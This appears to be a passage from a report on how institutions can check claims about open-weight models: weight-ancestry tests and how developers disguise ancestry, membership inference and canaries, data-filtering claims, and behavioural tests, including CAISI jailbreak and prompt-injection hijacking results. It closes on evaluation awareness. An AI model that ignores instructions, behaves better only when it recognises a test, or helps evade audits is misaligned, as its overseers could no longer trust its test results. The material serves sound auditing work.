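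*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two sets of weights share an origin. The null hypothesis is that developers started training the two models from independent random weights. Two models therefore count as independent even if they were trained on the same data, or if one was trained on the other's answers.

The test relies on a symmetry in language models. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, which compute intermediate numbers. Swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the model's output. The initial weights are random and standard training methods treat all units alike, so every order of the units is equally likely. Similar units in two independently trained models would therefore share positions only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the weights but keeps the units in the same order.

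Suppose a layer has four units, and an auditor pairs each unit in model A with the most similar one in model B. If the models are independent, all 24 possible pairings are equally likely, so the chance that unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on is 1 in 24, which is the p-value for a perfect match. A layer in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 11,008 units, so even rough agreement in order would be extremely unlikely if the models were independent. Zhu and colleagues measure the agreement with a rank correlation, convert it to a p-value for each layer, and combine the results across layers.

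A more direct test shuffles the units of one model 99 times and checks whether the unshuffled model resembles a second model more closely than the shuffled copies do. The test works with any measure of similarity, but with 99 shuffles the p-value can't go below 1 in 100.

Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture. According to public documentation, 69 of the pairs were related. The unit-matching tests gave negligible p-values for all 69 related pairs but for none of the 141 unrelated ones. Comparing the models' output probabilities worked much worse. By that measure, Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than some unrelated models were.

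Extensive further training did not hide a model's origin. Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama and was trained on 750 billion additional tokens, more than a third of the number used for Llama 2. The test still gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. Zhu and colleagues got an equally small value when they compared Llama 2 70B with Miqu, a leaked 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same architecture but was initialized independently, gave 0.57.

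Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data with different random starts, to see whether shared data alone could cause a false alarm. They ran four tests at four points in training, and one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. An institution can avoid most such false alarms by setting a much stricter threshold, such as one in a million. It would still usually detect related models, because their p-values tend to be far lower than that.

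### Disguised models

Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can shuffle its hidden units after fine-tuning. The model's outputs stay the same, but its units no longer line up with those of the original, so the test above fails.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In the architecture they studied, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle has to move both sets together to preserve the model's answers. The auditor matches the units of the two models twice, once using each set. If the models are related, the two matchings agree, whatever order the units are in. The result behaved like a p-value on the 141 unrelated pairs, though it hasn't been proven to be one, and it was practically zero for every related pair. It stayed practically zero when they replaced each of the 32 layers in turn with a wider one trained from scratch. The test also works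 on models of different sizes, and they used it to work out which layers Meta kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, took a different approach in August 2026. Instead of matching shuffled units, they compare a quantity that shuffling can't change. In the toy model *y* = *uvx* from the first section, for example, the two training runs produced different weights but the same product, *uv* = 6. In a language model, the auditor multiplies the matrix of weights leading out of a layer's hidden units by the matrix leading into them:

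*M* = *W*ₒᵤₜ *W*ᵢₙ.

Shuffling the units rearranges the columns of one matrix and the rows of the other in the same way, so *M* stays the same. Scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor also leaves *M* unchanged.

However, *M* can't be compared directly between models, because training gives even unrelated models a similar pattern along its diagonal. Thakur and Khoury subtract the average of the diagonal entries from each diagonal entry. This removes the shared pattern and leaves a remainder specific to the model, which they call a residual signature. The final score is the average similarity between the two models' signatures across all layers. It is near 1 for close relatives and near 0 for unrelated models.

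For Llama 2 7B, two lightly fine-tuned descendants scored above 0.99, Code Llama scored 0.34, and seven unrelated models scored at most 0.0004. In a separate benchmark of small GPT-2-style models, a descendant that had lost 70% of its weights still scored 0.86, while no unrelated model scored above 0.004.

Thakur and Khoury also shuffled the hidden units of public models from four families. This changed their scores by less than one part in ten million, whereas a plain comparison of the weights lost more than 93% of its signal. In tests on much smaller networks, their score withstood rescaling, both alone and combined with shuffling and further fine-tuning.

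A more determined attacker can lower the score further by training the model specifically to do so. When Thakur and Khoury tried this on a small network, its score fell to the range of unrelated models while its performance dropped by only 1.5%. Pushing the score reliably below that range reduced performance by 12%. They did not establish how much performance a large language model would lose under the same attack, so a low score is weak evidence that a model is unrelated if its supplier has a strong motive to hide something.

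The method also requires two models with the same number of layers and the same width, plus several unrelated models of that shape to set the threshold. With only seven unrelated models, the lowest p-value it can support is 1 in 8. The gap between 0.34 and 0.0004 is much more convincing than a p-value of 1 in 8. However, less common architectures may have hardly any unrelated models to compare with.

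### Testing ancestry from answers alone

A vendor may offer a model only through an API and say it trained the model from scratch. For this situation, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only the model's answers.

The tester sends the same random prompts to the vendor's model and a suspected parent, and records how often both produce the same next token. The prompts avoid obvious continuations, since almost any model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way. Unrelated models still agree sometimes, so the tester also measures how often the vendor's model agrees with control models that are definitely not its ancestors. The tester reports a match only if the suspected parent's agreement rate is higher than each control's by a statistically significant margin, after correcting for multiple tests.

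For example, suppose the vendor's model agrees with the suspected parent on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30%. The typical error from chance in that gap is about 1.2 percentage points, so a 20-point difference is strong evidence of a match. If the closest control had agreed on 49%, the tester could not report a match.

Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. It found 80–90% of the derived models (recall), and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct (precision). Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test began to pick up weak similarities between unrelated models.

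Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, it fell to 55% in one benchmark and below 10% in the other, which included many specialised models. Two medical models may agree simply because both learned medical language, so a hospital should use other medical models as controls. Nikolić and colleagues tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, and did not test against anyone who knew about the method and tried to evade it.

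### How many alarms are right

A method with 90% precision in a benchmark will probably be less precise when an institution uses it, because precision falls when fewer of the models tested are derived from others. In the larger of the two benchmarks, 383 of the 531 models were derived. The share with a hidden parent is probably much smaller among the models that suppliers offer to a bank as original work.

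Suppose suppliers submit 1,000 models as original but hide the ancestry of 10% of them. Suppose also that the bank's test detects 85% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the honest submissions.

| | Hidden ancestry | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 85 | 45 | 130 |
| No alarm | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 85 of the 130 alarms (about 65%) are correct. If just 1% of suppliers hid their model's ancestry, that figure would fall to about 15%. The bank should therefore respond to an alarm by asking for the weights or training records, and not accuse the supplier on this evidence alone. The absence of an alarm is more reliable in this example, since fewer than 2% of the models that raise no alarm have a hidden parent.

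If the supplier provides the weights, the tests by Zhu and colleagues can settle most of these cases. At a significance threshold of one in a million, their first test would almost never flag an independently trained model by chance.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Most institutions will not write these tests themselves. In April 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free toolkit that compares models' configuration files, tokenizers and weights (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 2026). It runs on ordinary processors, without the GPUs needed to use a large model.

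The toolkit works in two stages. It first compares the configuration files, which takes milliseconds, and then examines the weights if the result is unclear. The second stage combines five measurements into a score from 0 to 1:

- how the model arranges tokens relative to one another in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them;
- how large those embeddings are;
- the values in the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning barely changes;
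- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer;
- how closely a sample of individual weights matches.

Cisco treats a score of 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin. It leaves tokenizers out of the score because unrelated developers often use the same one.

The toolkit can compare two models or scan one against Cisco's database, which covered about 150 base models at launch. In Cisco's test of 111 pairs, about half of them related, the toolkit misclassified four. All four involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. Cisco chose the 111 pairs itself, and the toolkit has no equivalent of the p-values in Zhu and colleagues' first test.

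Users should look at the weight comparison even when the first stage gives a confident answer. Cisco says identical configurations can establish a relationship, but warns that a configuration file can't show whether a developer copied the weights. OpenLLaMA, for example, is an independent reproduction of Llama's architecture. Without a separate download of weight fingerprints, scans rely only on configuration and tokenizer data, according to Cisco's *Model provenance detection and family identification toolkit*.

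In August 2026 Cisco and VAIL, a company that compares models by their behaviour, published *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah et al., 2026), a test of both companies' methods on NVIDIA's Nemotron family. NVIDIA built some Nemotron models from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from its own weights. The researchers looked up each Nemotron model's nearest neighbours in the two companies' catalogues and counted how many were Qwen models.

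| Origin of the Nemotron models' weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights (Cisco) | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documentation. The weights of the NVIDIA-built models were no closer to Qwen's than average, but their behaviour was closer. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain this, although Chang and colleagues could not rule out chance or differences between the catalogues. These group averages don't establish any single model's parent, but they do show why a supplier's nationality is a poor guide to where its weights came from.

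### A dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its open-weight model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights varied in each layer of both models and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two patterns. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation, saying that it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model, that the architecture included its own innovations, and that its developers had followed the licences of the open-source code they used.

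A correlation of 0.927 is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models score as high. Developers use similar architectures and training methods, which could produce similar patterns from layer to layer. A bank considering a model under such an accusation should ask for a result with a known false-alarm rate, or at least for scores from many unrelated pairs. Zhu and colleagues' second test might apply here, but their exact test would not, because the two models have different architectures.

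### What ancestry tests miss

Every ancestry test compares a model with a particular candidate parent. If the real parent was never published or isn't on the auditor's list, the tests will find nothing. The correct conclusion is then "no match among the models tested", which is a weaker claim than "trained from scratch".

A match also doesn't show how two models are related. Either may derive from the other, or both may descend from a third. Release dates and documentation can often resolve this. Cisco's own standard requires more than statistical similarity to record that one model came from another: documentation that names the parent, verification of the checkpoints, or an authoritative outside analysis.

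The largest gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. A student that starts from random weights inherits none of the teacher's weights, so there is no weight ancestry to find. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, distilled students scored about 0.002, the same as unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues treat a student and its teacher as unrelated, as do Thakur and Khoury, while Cisco counts formal distillation as a provenance link, even though comparing weights may not reveal it. A registry should therefore record base weights and teacher models separately.

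DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models by training Llama and Qwen models on R1's answers. An ancestry test on a Llama-based version would correctly identify Llama but give no sign of DeepSeek's involvement, so a defence contractor could rely on a correct result and still break the ban on DeepSeek's models. A model trained on another model's answers can also pick up that model's traits, including unwanted ones. To learn which models' answers were used, an institution depends mostly on what the developer discloses about the training data.

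## Checking claims about the training data

Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private. An auditor who has only the weights can sometimes prove that a particular text was in that data, but can't prove that a text was absent. This is a problem for regulated users, because many of the claims they care about are claims of absence, such as "we trained on no personal data".

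### Extracting memorised text

Language models memorise some of their training text, particularly passages that appear many times. An auditor can test for this by giving the model the opening of a passage and checking whether the model continues it word for word. If the continuation is long and hard to guess, a match is very strong evidence that the passage was in the training data.

Suppose a model that has never seen a hospital's leaflet would still guess each next token correctly with a probability of 0.2. Its chance of reproducing 50 tokens in a row would be 0.2⁵⁰, or about 10⁻³⁵. After a million attempts, the chance of an accidental match would still be about 10⁻²⁹. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that the risk of a false match is at most roughly the number of prompts tried divided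 by the number of plausible continuations. Auditors should therefore use short prompts and unpredictable passages. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", that is no evidence of what it was trained on. Nor does a good summary of a book prove that the developer trained on the book, since the model could have learned the plot from Wikipedia.

Extraction shows that a text was in the training data, but not how it got there. A patient letter extracted from a model might have come from a news article that quoted it, or from another model's output. If extraction fails, the letter may still have been in the data. It may have appeared only once, too rarely for the model to reproduce it, or the auditor may not have found the right prompt.

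### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a document was in the training data even if the model can't recite it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tried it on hospital discharge records, among other data, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). Learning that a patient is in such a dataset can reveal something private about them.

For a language model, the simplest score is the average log-probability of the document's tokens:

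score = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ to the second, and so on. A higher score means the model predicted the text better. The auditor chooses a threshold and flags every document that scores above it. The true-positive rate is the share of training documents that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other documents that it wrongly flags. Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a random training document scores higher than a random document from outside the training data. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

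The main difficulty is that some texts are easier to predict than others, whether or not the model was trained on them. A standard loan disclaimer will score higher than a doctor's unusual notes, for example. Auditors can correct for this by scoring the same document with a reference model, ideally one trained in the same way but without that document.

Even using many reference models doesn't make membership inference reliable. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them, with up to a billion parameters each. When the target model had seen each document once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7. In one experiment, training twice on half as much data raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. The researchers also found no correlation between success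 at membership inference and at extraction, so an auditor can't substitute one for the other.

Larger models are not much easier to test. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods of detecting training documents on Ai2's OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The best methods had an average AUC of 0.68. Results improved as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters but levelled off at 32 billion. One of the best and simplest methods adjusts the model's score for how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. On the largest model, its AUC was 0.61 for pretraining data and 0.85 for data from the middle stage of training, where curated maths problems were especially easy to detect. This is some help to an institution that suspects a developer of training on benchmark questions, but much less for detecting ordinary web pages.

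### How much one document changes a model

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the most carefully controlled evidence in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the 50-billion-token middle stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model, using the same data in the same order as Ai2, except for some inserted documents. They inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty. Ai2's own model served as an almost perfect reference, which no auditor would have in practice.

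Among documents the model had not seen before, a single exposure raised the average log-probability per token by 0.022, making each token about 2% more likely. Scores vary so much between documents that a change this small is hard to detect. The table shows what share of the inserted documents the tests found at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Score | One threshold for all sources | Separate threshold for each source |
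|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison with the reference model | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Comparison standardised token by token | 8.8% | 31.4% |

Suppose an auditor uses the simple comparison with one threshold on 1,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training data. The test would flag about four of those 100 and nine of the other 900, so most of the flagged documents would not be from the training data. Of the roughly 987 documents it did not flag, about 96 (9.7%) would be from the training data. The figure was 10% before the test, so the auditor learns almost nothing when a document is not flagged.

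Repetition makes detection much easier. The test began to catch most of the inserted scientific papers somewhere between four and eight exposures. Timing also matters, because papers and pages inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. When Banaei and colleagues then put both models through Ai2's full post-training recipe, 89% of the remaining average effect persisted.

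Fine-tuned models are also easier to test, partly because testers can compare them with the base model. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.83 across six datasets. On one dataset, its method identified 19.8% of the training documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient notes should therefore treat the resulting weights as sensitive, even if the model never reproduces a note verbatim.

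### Pooling many documents

An institution may care more about a whole collection, such as a publisher's archive or a set of leaked records, than about one document. Dataset inference combines weak signals from many documents into one test, and *Excess Separability* (2026) describes it as a much easier statistical problem than testing a single document. Averaging over documents partly cancels out random variation. With 13 pairs, for example, the noise in the average is about 3.6 (√13) times smaller than in a single pair.

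Banaei and colleagues calculated how many matched pairs an auditor would need for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Reference model | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Ai2's model, trained on the same data without the inserted documents | 13 |
| A model trained by the same recipe with the data in a different order | 14 |
| The published checkpoint from before this stage of training | 87 |

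Thirteen pairs is not many, but an auditor needs a similar document outside the training data for each document being tested, because the comparison can mislead without one. In the experiment, inserting a scientific paper raised its score by 0.023 more than its partner's. But papers that the team never inserted also gained 0.042, because the model had been trained on similar papers. An auditor who compared the two models only on the papers that were never inserted might have wrongly concluded that the developer had trained on them.

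### Why the false-positive rate is usually unknown

An accusation based on membership inference is credible only if the test has a low false-positive rate. This rate is the probability that the test would flag the document if the developer had trained the same model without it. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can establish this rate for a large model whose training data is secret. Measuring it would require training such models, but outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the exact procedure, and could rarely afford the computing power even if they did.

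One way researchers have tried to measure the error rate of a test for training data is to run it on documents published after the model's training ended, which the model cannot have seen. But newer documents mention newer events and may differ in style, so a test can separate old documents from new ones without detecting whether the model was trained on them. Shi and colleagues found that mismatched sets of documents could shift a method's AUC by as much as 0.42.

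An auditor could reduce the mismatch by comparing documents from just before and just after the cutoff date. This works only for documents from that short period, and the developer may have collected a particular website's pages much earlier. Official cutoff dates can also be wrong, so some supposedly unseen documents may have been in the training data.

Others have proposed testing whether a model was trained on a published text by comparing how well it predicts that text and unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on the web, but not on the books, would still predict the published text better than the Leo Osborne version, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. The test would therefore wrongly flag a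 developer who had removed the books from the training data.

This argument is consistent with Banaei and colleagues' results. They could build a proper comparison because Ai2 had published its data, code and checkpoints. Membership inference therefore works best when the training data is public, which is also when institutions need it least, because they can search the corpus for the document.

Zhang and colleagues set a standard suitable for convincing a judge. A bank deciding whether to ask a supplier a question needs less evidence, but it should not record a membership score for a model with secret training data as if it were the result of a test with a known error rate.

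### Planted strings and watermarks

Data owners can avoid the problem if they prepare before they publish. A hospital could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one by lot, and hide it in the code of its web pages, where readers won't see it but a scraper may collect it. Such a planted string is called a canary. When a developer later releases a model, the hospital scores all 1,000 strings and ranks them. If the developer did not train on the canary, it is no more likely to come first than any of the others. In general, for *N* possible strings and a rule that counts any rank up to *k* as a detection,

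false-positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*.

If the canary ranks first among 1,000 strings, the false-positive risk is therefore at most 0.1%, and the hospital does not need to know how the developer trained the model. Zhang and colleagues require that the hospital choose the string at random and that the string, unlike Harry Potter's name, have no influence on other pages. A low rank proves little, since the developer's software may have removed the hidden text or the text may have appeared too few times during training.

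Watermarks work in a similar way. A publisher uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary in two and slightly favours words from one half when generating text. A model trained on enough of that text picks up the same preference. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers can detect this with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

A bank can use canaries to protect its own data, for example by planting them in documents it gives to a supplier and later checking whether they turn up in the supplier's other models. But canaries are little use to a bank that has just downloaded a model and wants to know what it was trained on, because it is too late to plant any. Such a bank could ask publishers or hospitals that planted canaries to share their results. Otherwise, extraction is the only one of these methods that gives it sound evidence, and only about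 text that the model memorised.

### Claims that data was left out

A developer may claim that it trained on no personal data, no copyrighted books or no cyberattack material. Extracting a medical record from the model would refute the first claim, but failed extractions cannot confirm it, however many there are. Membership inference is not much better, as the example of 1,000 documents showed.

A claim that certain data was excluded is easier to check if it describes what the developer did. "We removed every document that this published program flagged" is more useful than "no personal data", because an auditor can run the program on sample documents and measure how much it misses. If the raw data contained 100 million phone numbers and the program caught 99% of them, a million would remain.

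Evidence on how well filtering works is mixed. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that substantially reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. It used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Another attempt, on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, was ineffective. Differences in results are hard to explain because model cards (the short documents developers publish to describe their models) often omit how much data the developer filtered out.

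Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is unusually well documented. During development, Moonshot found that the model was getting better at hacking and traced this to security content in its mid-training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. According to Maier, the company then removed security-related data from both stages while keeping general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

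Moonshot measured the effect of the removal with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin also gives Moonshot's scores for the earlier Kimi K3 (33.3%) and for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash (85.7%).

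This comparison of versions with and without the removal is better evidence than most exclusion claims come with. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which suggests that the removal made it somewhat worse at hacking, if Moonshot changed nothing else between the versions.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tasks in the test. All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, in which the models would have solved 19, 17, 7 and 18, but they also fit any multiple of 21. If there were only 21 tasks, the removal lowered the model's score by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. The same percentages on 210 tasks would be much more convincing.

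Even a real drop would not show that Moonshot removed all the cyberattack material. The released model scored far higher than Kimi K3, so either general coding practice also teaches hacking or the filter missed a lot, and the scores don't show which. As Maier describes it, the claim covers only mid-training and reinforcement learning, so K3.1 Pro may have kept whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining.

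Outsiders can't repeat Moonshot's comparison without the unfiltered version. A bank could reasonably record that Moonshot says it removed security data at two stages, and that the model can still write working exploits. The second point is more important for deciding what the model may connect to. A bank should not give K3.1 Pro broad access to its network on the grounds that the developer filtered the data.

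### Data summaries and model cards

Developers that keep their data private often publish a description of it. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on an earlier model, says that the company built K2.5 by training Kimi K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Both sets of weights are public, so an institution can use an ancestry test to check whether K2.5 came from K2, and anyone can try the model on images. But the weights don't record how many tokens the developer used, so an outsider would probably never know if the true figure were 12 trillion. The total also doesn't show whether the text included medical records.

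Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Moonshot described how it collected the data for Kimi K3 but did not release the datasets. A description of the method can help an auditor decide which questions to ask, such as how the company handled personal details, but the auditor can't use it to check the answers.

A list of named datasets is more useful. Ai2's list for OLMo 2 includes the filtered web crawl DCLM-Baseline, the StarCoder collection of program code, the peS2o collection of academic papers, and Wikipedia. An auditor can download these and see what they contain. If the list is partial, an auditor can check only part of the data. For example, a hospital could search the public NVIDIA datasets in Motif 3's corpus for its patients' names, but even if it found none, the names could still be in the roughly 30% of the corpus that came from elsewhere.

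An auditor can also compare the model's output with the developer's summary of its training data, including the public summary that EU law requires. If the developer says its data ends in March but the model can describe events from August, the date is wrong or the list of sources is incomplete. The summary is also wrong if the model recites long passages found only on a website the developer says it excluded. A summary that passes these checks is more credible, but it could still leave things out.

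### Searching a published corpus

When a developer publishes the whole corpus, an institution can search it directly for particular texts. A hospital can look for patient identifiers, and a bank can check whether its own evaluation questions were in the training data. Shi and colleagues used infini-gram, an index that quickly finds phrases of any length in a very large body of text. They counted a document as unseen only if fewer than 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared in the model's training data.

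It can be hard to tell whether a document was in the training data, even with the full corpus. For two of the sources they examined, Shi and colleagues found no candidate documents that passed this filter. Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's pretraining and mid-training data for exact overlaps of at least 40 words, and discarded 156 documents they had expected to be new to the model. They acknowledge that shorter overlaps and heavy paraphrases may remain. A hospital searching for a patient's name would likewise miss a record that describes the patient without naming them.

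Publishing the data also creates legal risk for developers, because anyone can search it for copyrighted or personal material. Zingg and colleagues write that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less of their training data. They add that the risk may extend to users, who could lose access to a model or face liability. An institution that finds personal data in a published corpus has to deal with a problem it might never have discovered if the corpus were closed.

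A search finds only what somebody thought to look for, and the rest is too large for people to read. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens are roughly 4.4 trillion words, which would take one person almost 150,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year. Software can read much faster, but it makes mistakes. If a program searching for medical records in a corpus of 5 billion documents wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, reviewers would have about 5 million false alarms to check.

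Random sampling is good at finding common problems but not rare ones. If an auditor reads 10,000 randomly chosen documents and finds no medical records, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of the documents are medical records. In a corpus of 5 billion documents, that still allows for 1.5 million records. If there were only 300, even a sample of a million documents would have a 94% chance of missing them all. Sampling also cannot rule out the few poisoned documents that a backdoor may need.

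## Checking claims about alignment

A developer that says it has aligned a model is claiming both that it trained the model in some way, such as by rewarding answers that followed a written set of rules, and that the model now follows those rules. An institution can test the second claim, within limits. It has much less evidence for checking the first, and a model can misbehave even if the first is true.

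### Whether the stated training took place

Suppose a developer says it taught a model to refuse requests for help with fraud, using thousands of examples that its own staff wrote. If the model refuses such requests in a bank's tests, the developer may have trained it that way, or it may have copied refusals from another company's model. As with Moonshot's removal of hacking data, the test result doesn't show which method the developer used. If the model does badly in the tests, the developer's claim could still be true, because the model may have learned little from the training.

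An auditor can learn more if the developer also publishes the base model, because the auditor can then compare the two versions to find out what training changed. This is called model diffing. The simplest way to do it is to ask both versions the same questions. If the base model helps with fraud and the final model refuses, something done between the two versions caused the refusals. If the two sets of weights were identical, the claim of post-training would be false.

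A more informative comparison uses activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads. The auditor gives both versions of the model the same text, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and looks for patterns in the differences. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 work in which Minder and colleagues gave this task to an AI agent. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than methods limited to questioning the model.

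Diffing works best when the fine-tuning was narrow. If a supplier says it adapted a public model to insurance letters, diffing could support that claim, but it could not show that the supplier used no other training data. Full post-training mixes mathematics, code, conversation and safety, so its traces are harder to separate. An auditor who compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Kimi K3, for example, would see the combined effect of everything Moonshot did between the two.

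### What a test without failures proves

To test behaviour, an institution writes prompts, collects the model's answers and counts the failures. Even if it finds none, the failure rate may not be zero. If the model fails on a share *p* of inputs, and the institution draws *n* prompts independently and at random, the probability of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing all 3,000, and a model with a higher failure rate is even less likely to pass. If a model passes them all, the institution can therefore take 0.1% as a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. With no failures in *n* prompts, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 prompts. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

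Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the use. An insurer that sends a million letters a year could still send up to 1,000 bad ones.

The bound also applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose a bank's model gives unlawful advice whenever a customer mentions bankruptcy, which happens in one message in 5,000. A random sample of 3,000 messages has a 55% chance of including none of them. The bank's bound would be correct, since the overall failure rate is 0.02%, but every customer who mentioned bankruptcy would get unlawful advice. The bank should test rare but serious situations separately. If the model handled 300 bankruptcy messages without a failure, the upper bound for those messages would be about 1%.

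Similar prompts provide less evidence than independent ones. A suite of 100 questions, each reworded 30 times, contains 3,000 prompts but may provide little more evidence than 100 would, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate near 3%. The bound also depends on how reliably the person or program grading the responses detects failures. If the grader misses one failure in five, the bound for 3,000 independent prompts rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

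### US government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes evaluations of Chinese open-weight models. Its headline findings on DeepSeek's and Moonshot's recent models concern capability. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute reported on Kimi K3's hacking ability. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed. These results help an institution judge how much damage a model could do, but they don't measure whether it would refuse.

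An opinion article on the law and policy site Just Security reports that one DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to help with hacking and online fraud. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives more detail and compares GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without extra filters, much as a bank might.

| What CAISI tested | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
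|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round refusals) | Refused most |
| Developing working exploits | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
| Hidden instructions in emails, calendars and documents | Four malicious tasks, using the best of 31 public attacks | Never hijacked |
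| The same, with attacks tailored to the model | One malicious task, five runs of an automated attacker | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but less long than US closed models |
| Sensitive biology questions | Private question set, with and without jailbreaks | Answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than US ones |

GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but did the same kind of work when requests left the purpose out. A tester who ran only the first set of requests would have thought the model quite cautious about hacking.

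The hijacking results matter most to an insurer whose model reads claimants' documents. They are encouraging, but an attacker can download the weights and tailor an attack to the model, so the insurer should rely more on the results for tailored attacks than on those for public ones.

The samples are so small that even a perfect record on 30 requests would leave an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, and that assumes CAISI's requests are typical of what attackers ask. CAISI tested the US models with their developers' usual filters switched on, so the comparison shows what a customer gets from each product. An institution that adds its own filters to GLM-5.2 might narrow the gap.

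Results for one version may not hold for the next. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3, which repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

### Models that recognise a test

Test prompts often differ from real ones. For example, they may involve an invented company or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. A model that can tell tests from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave better when tested.

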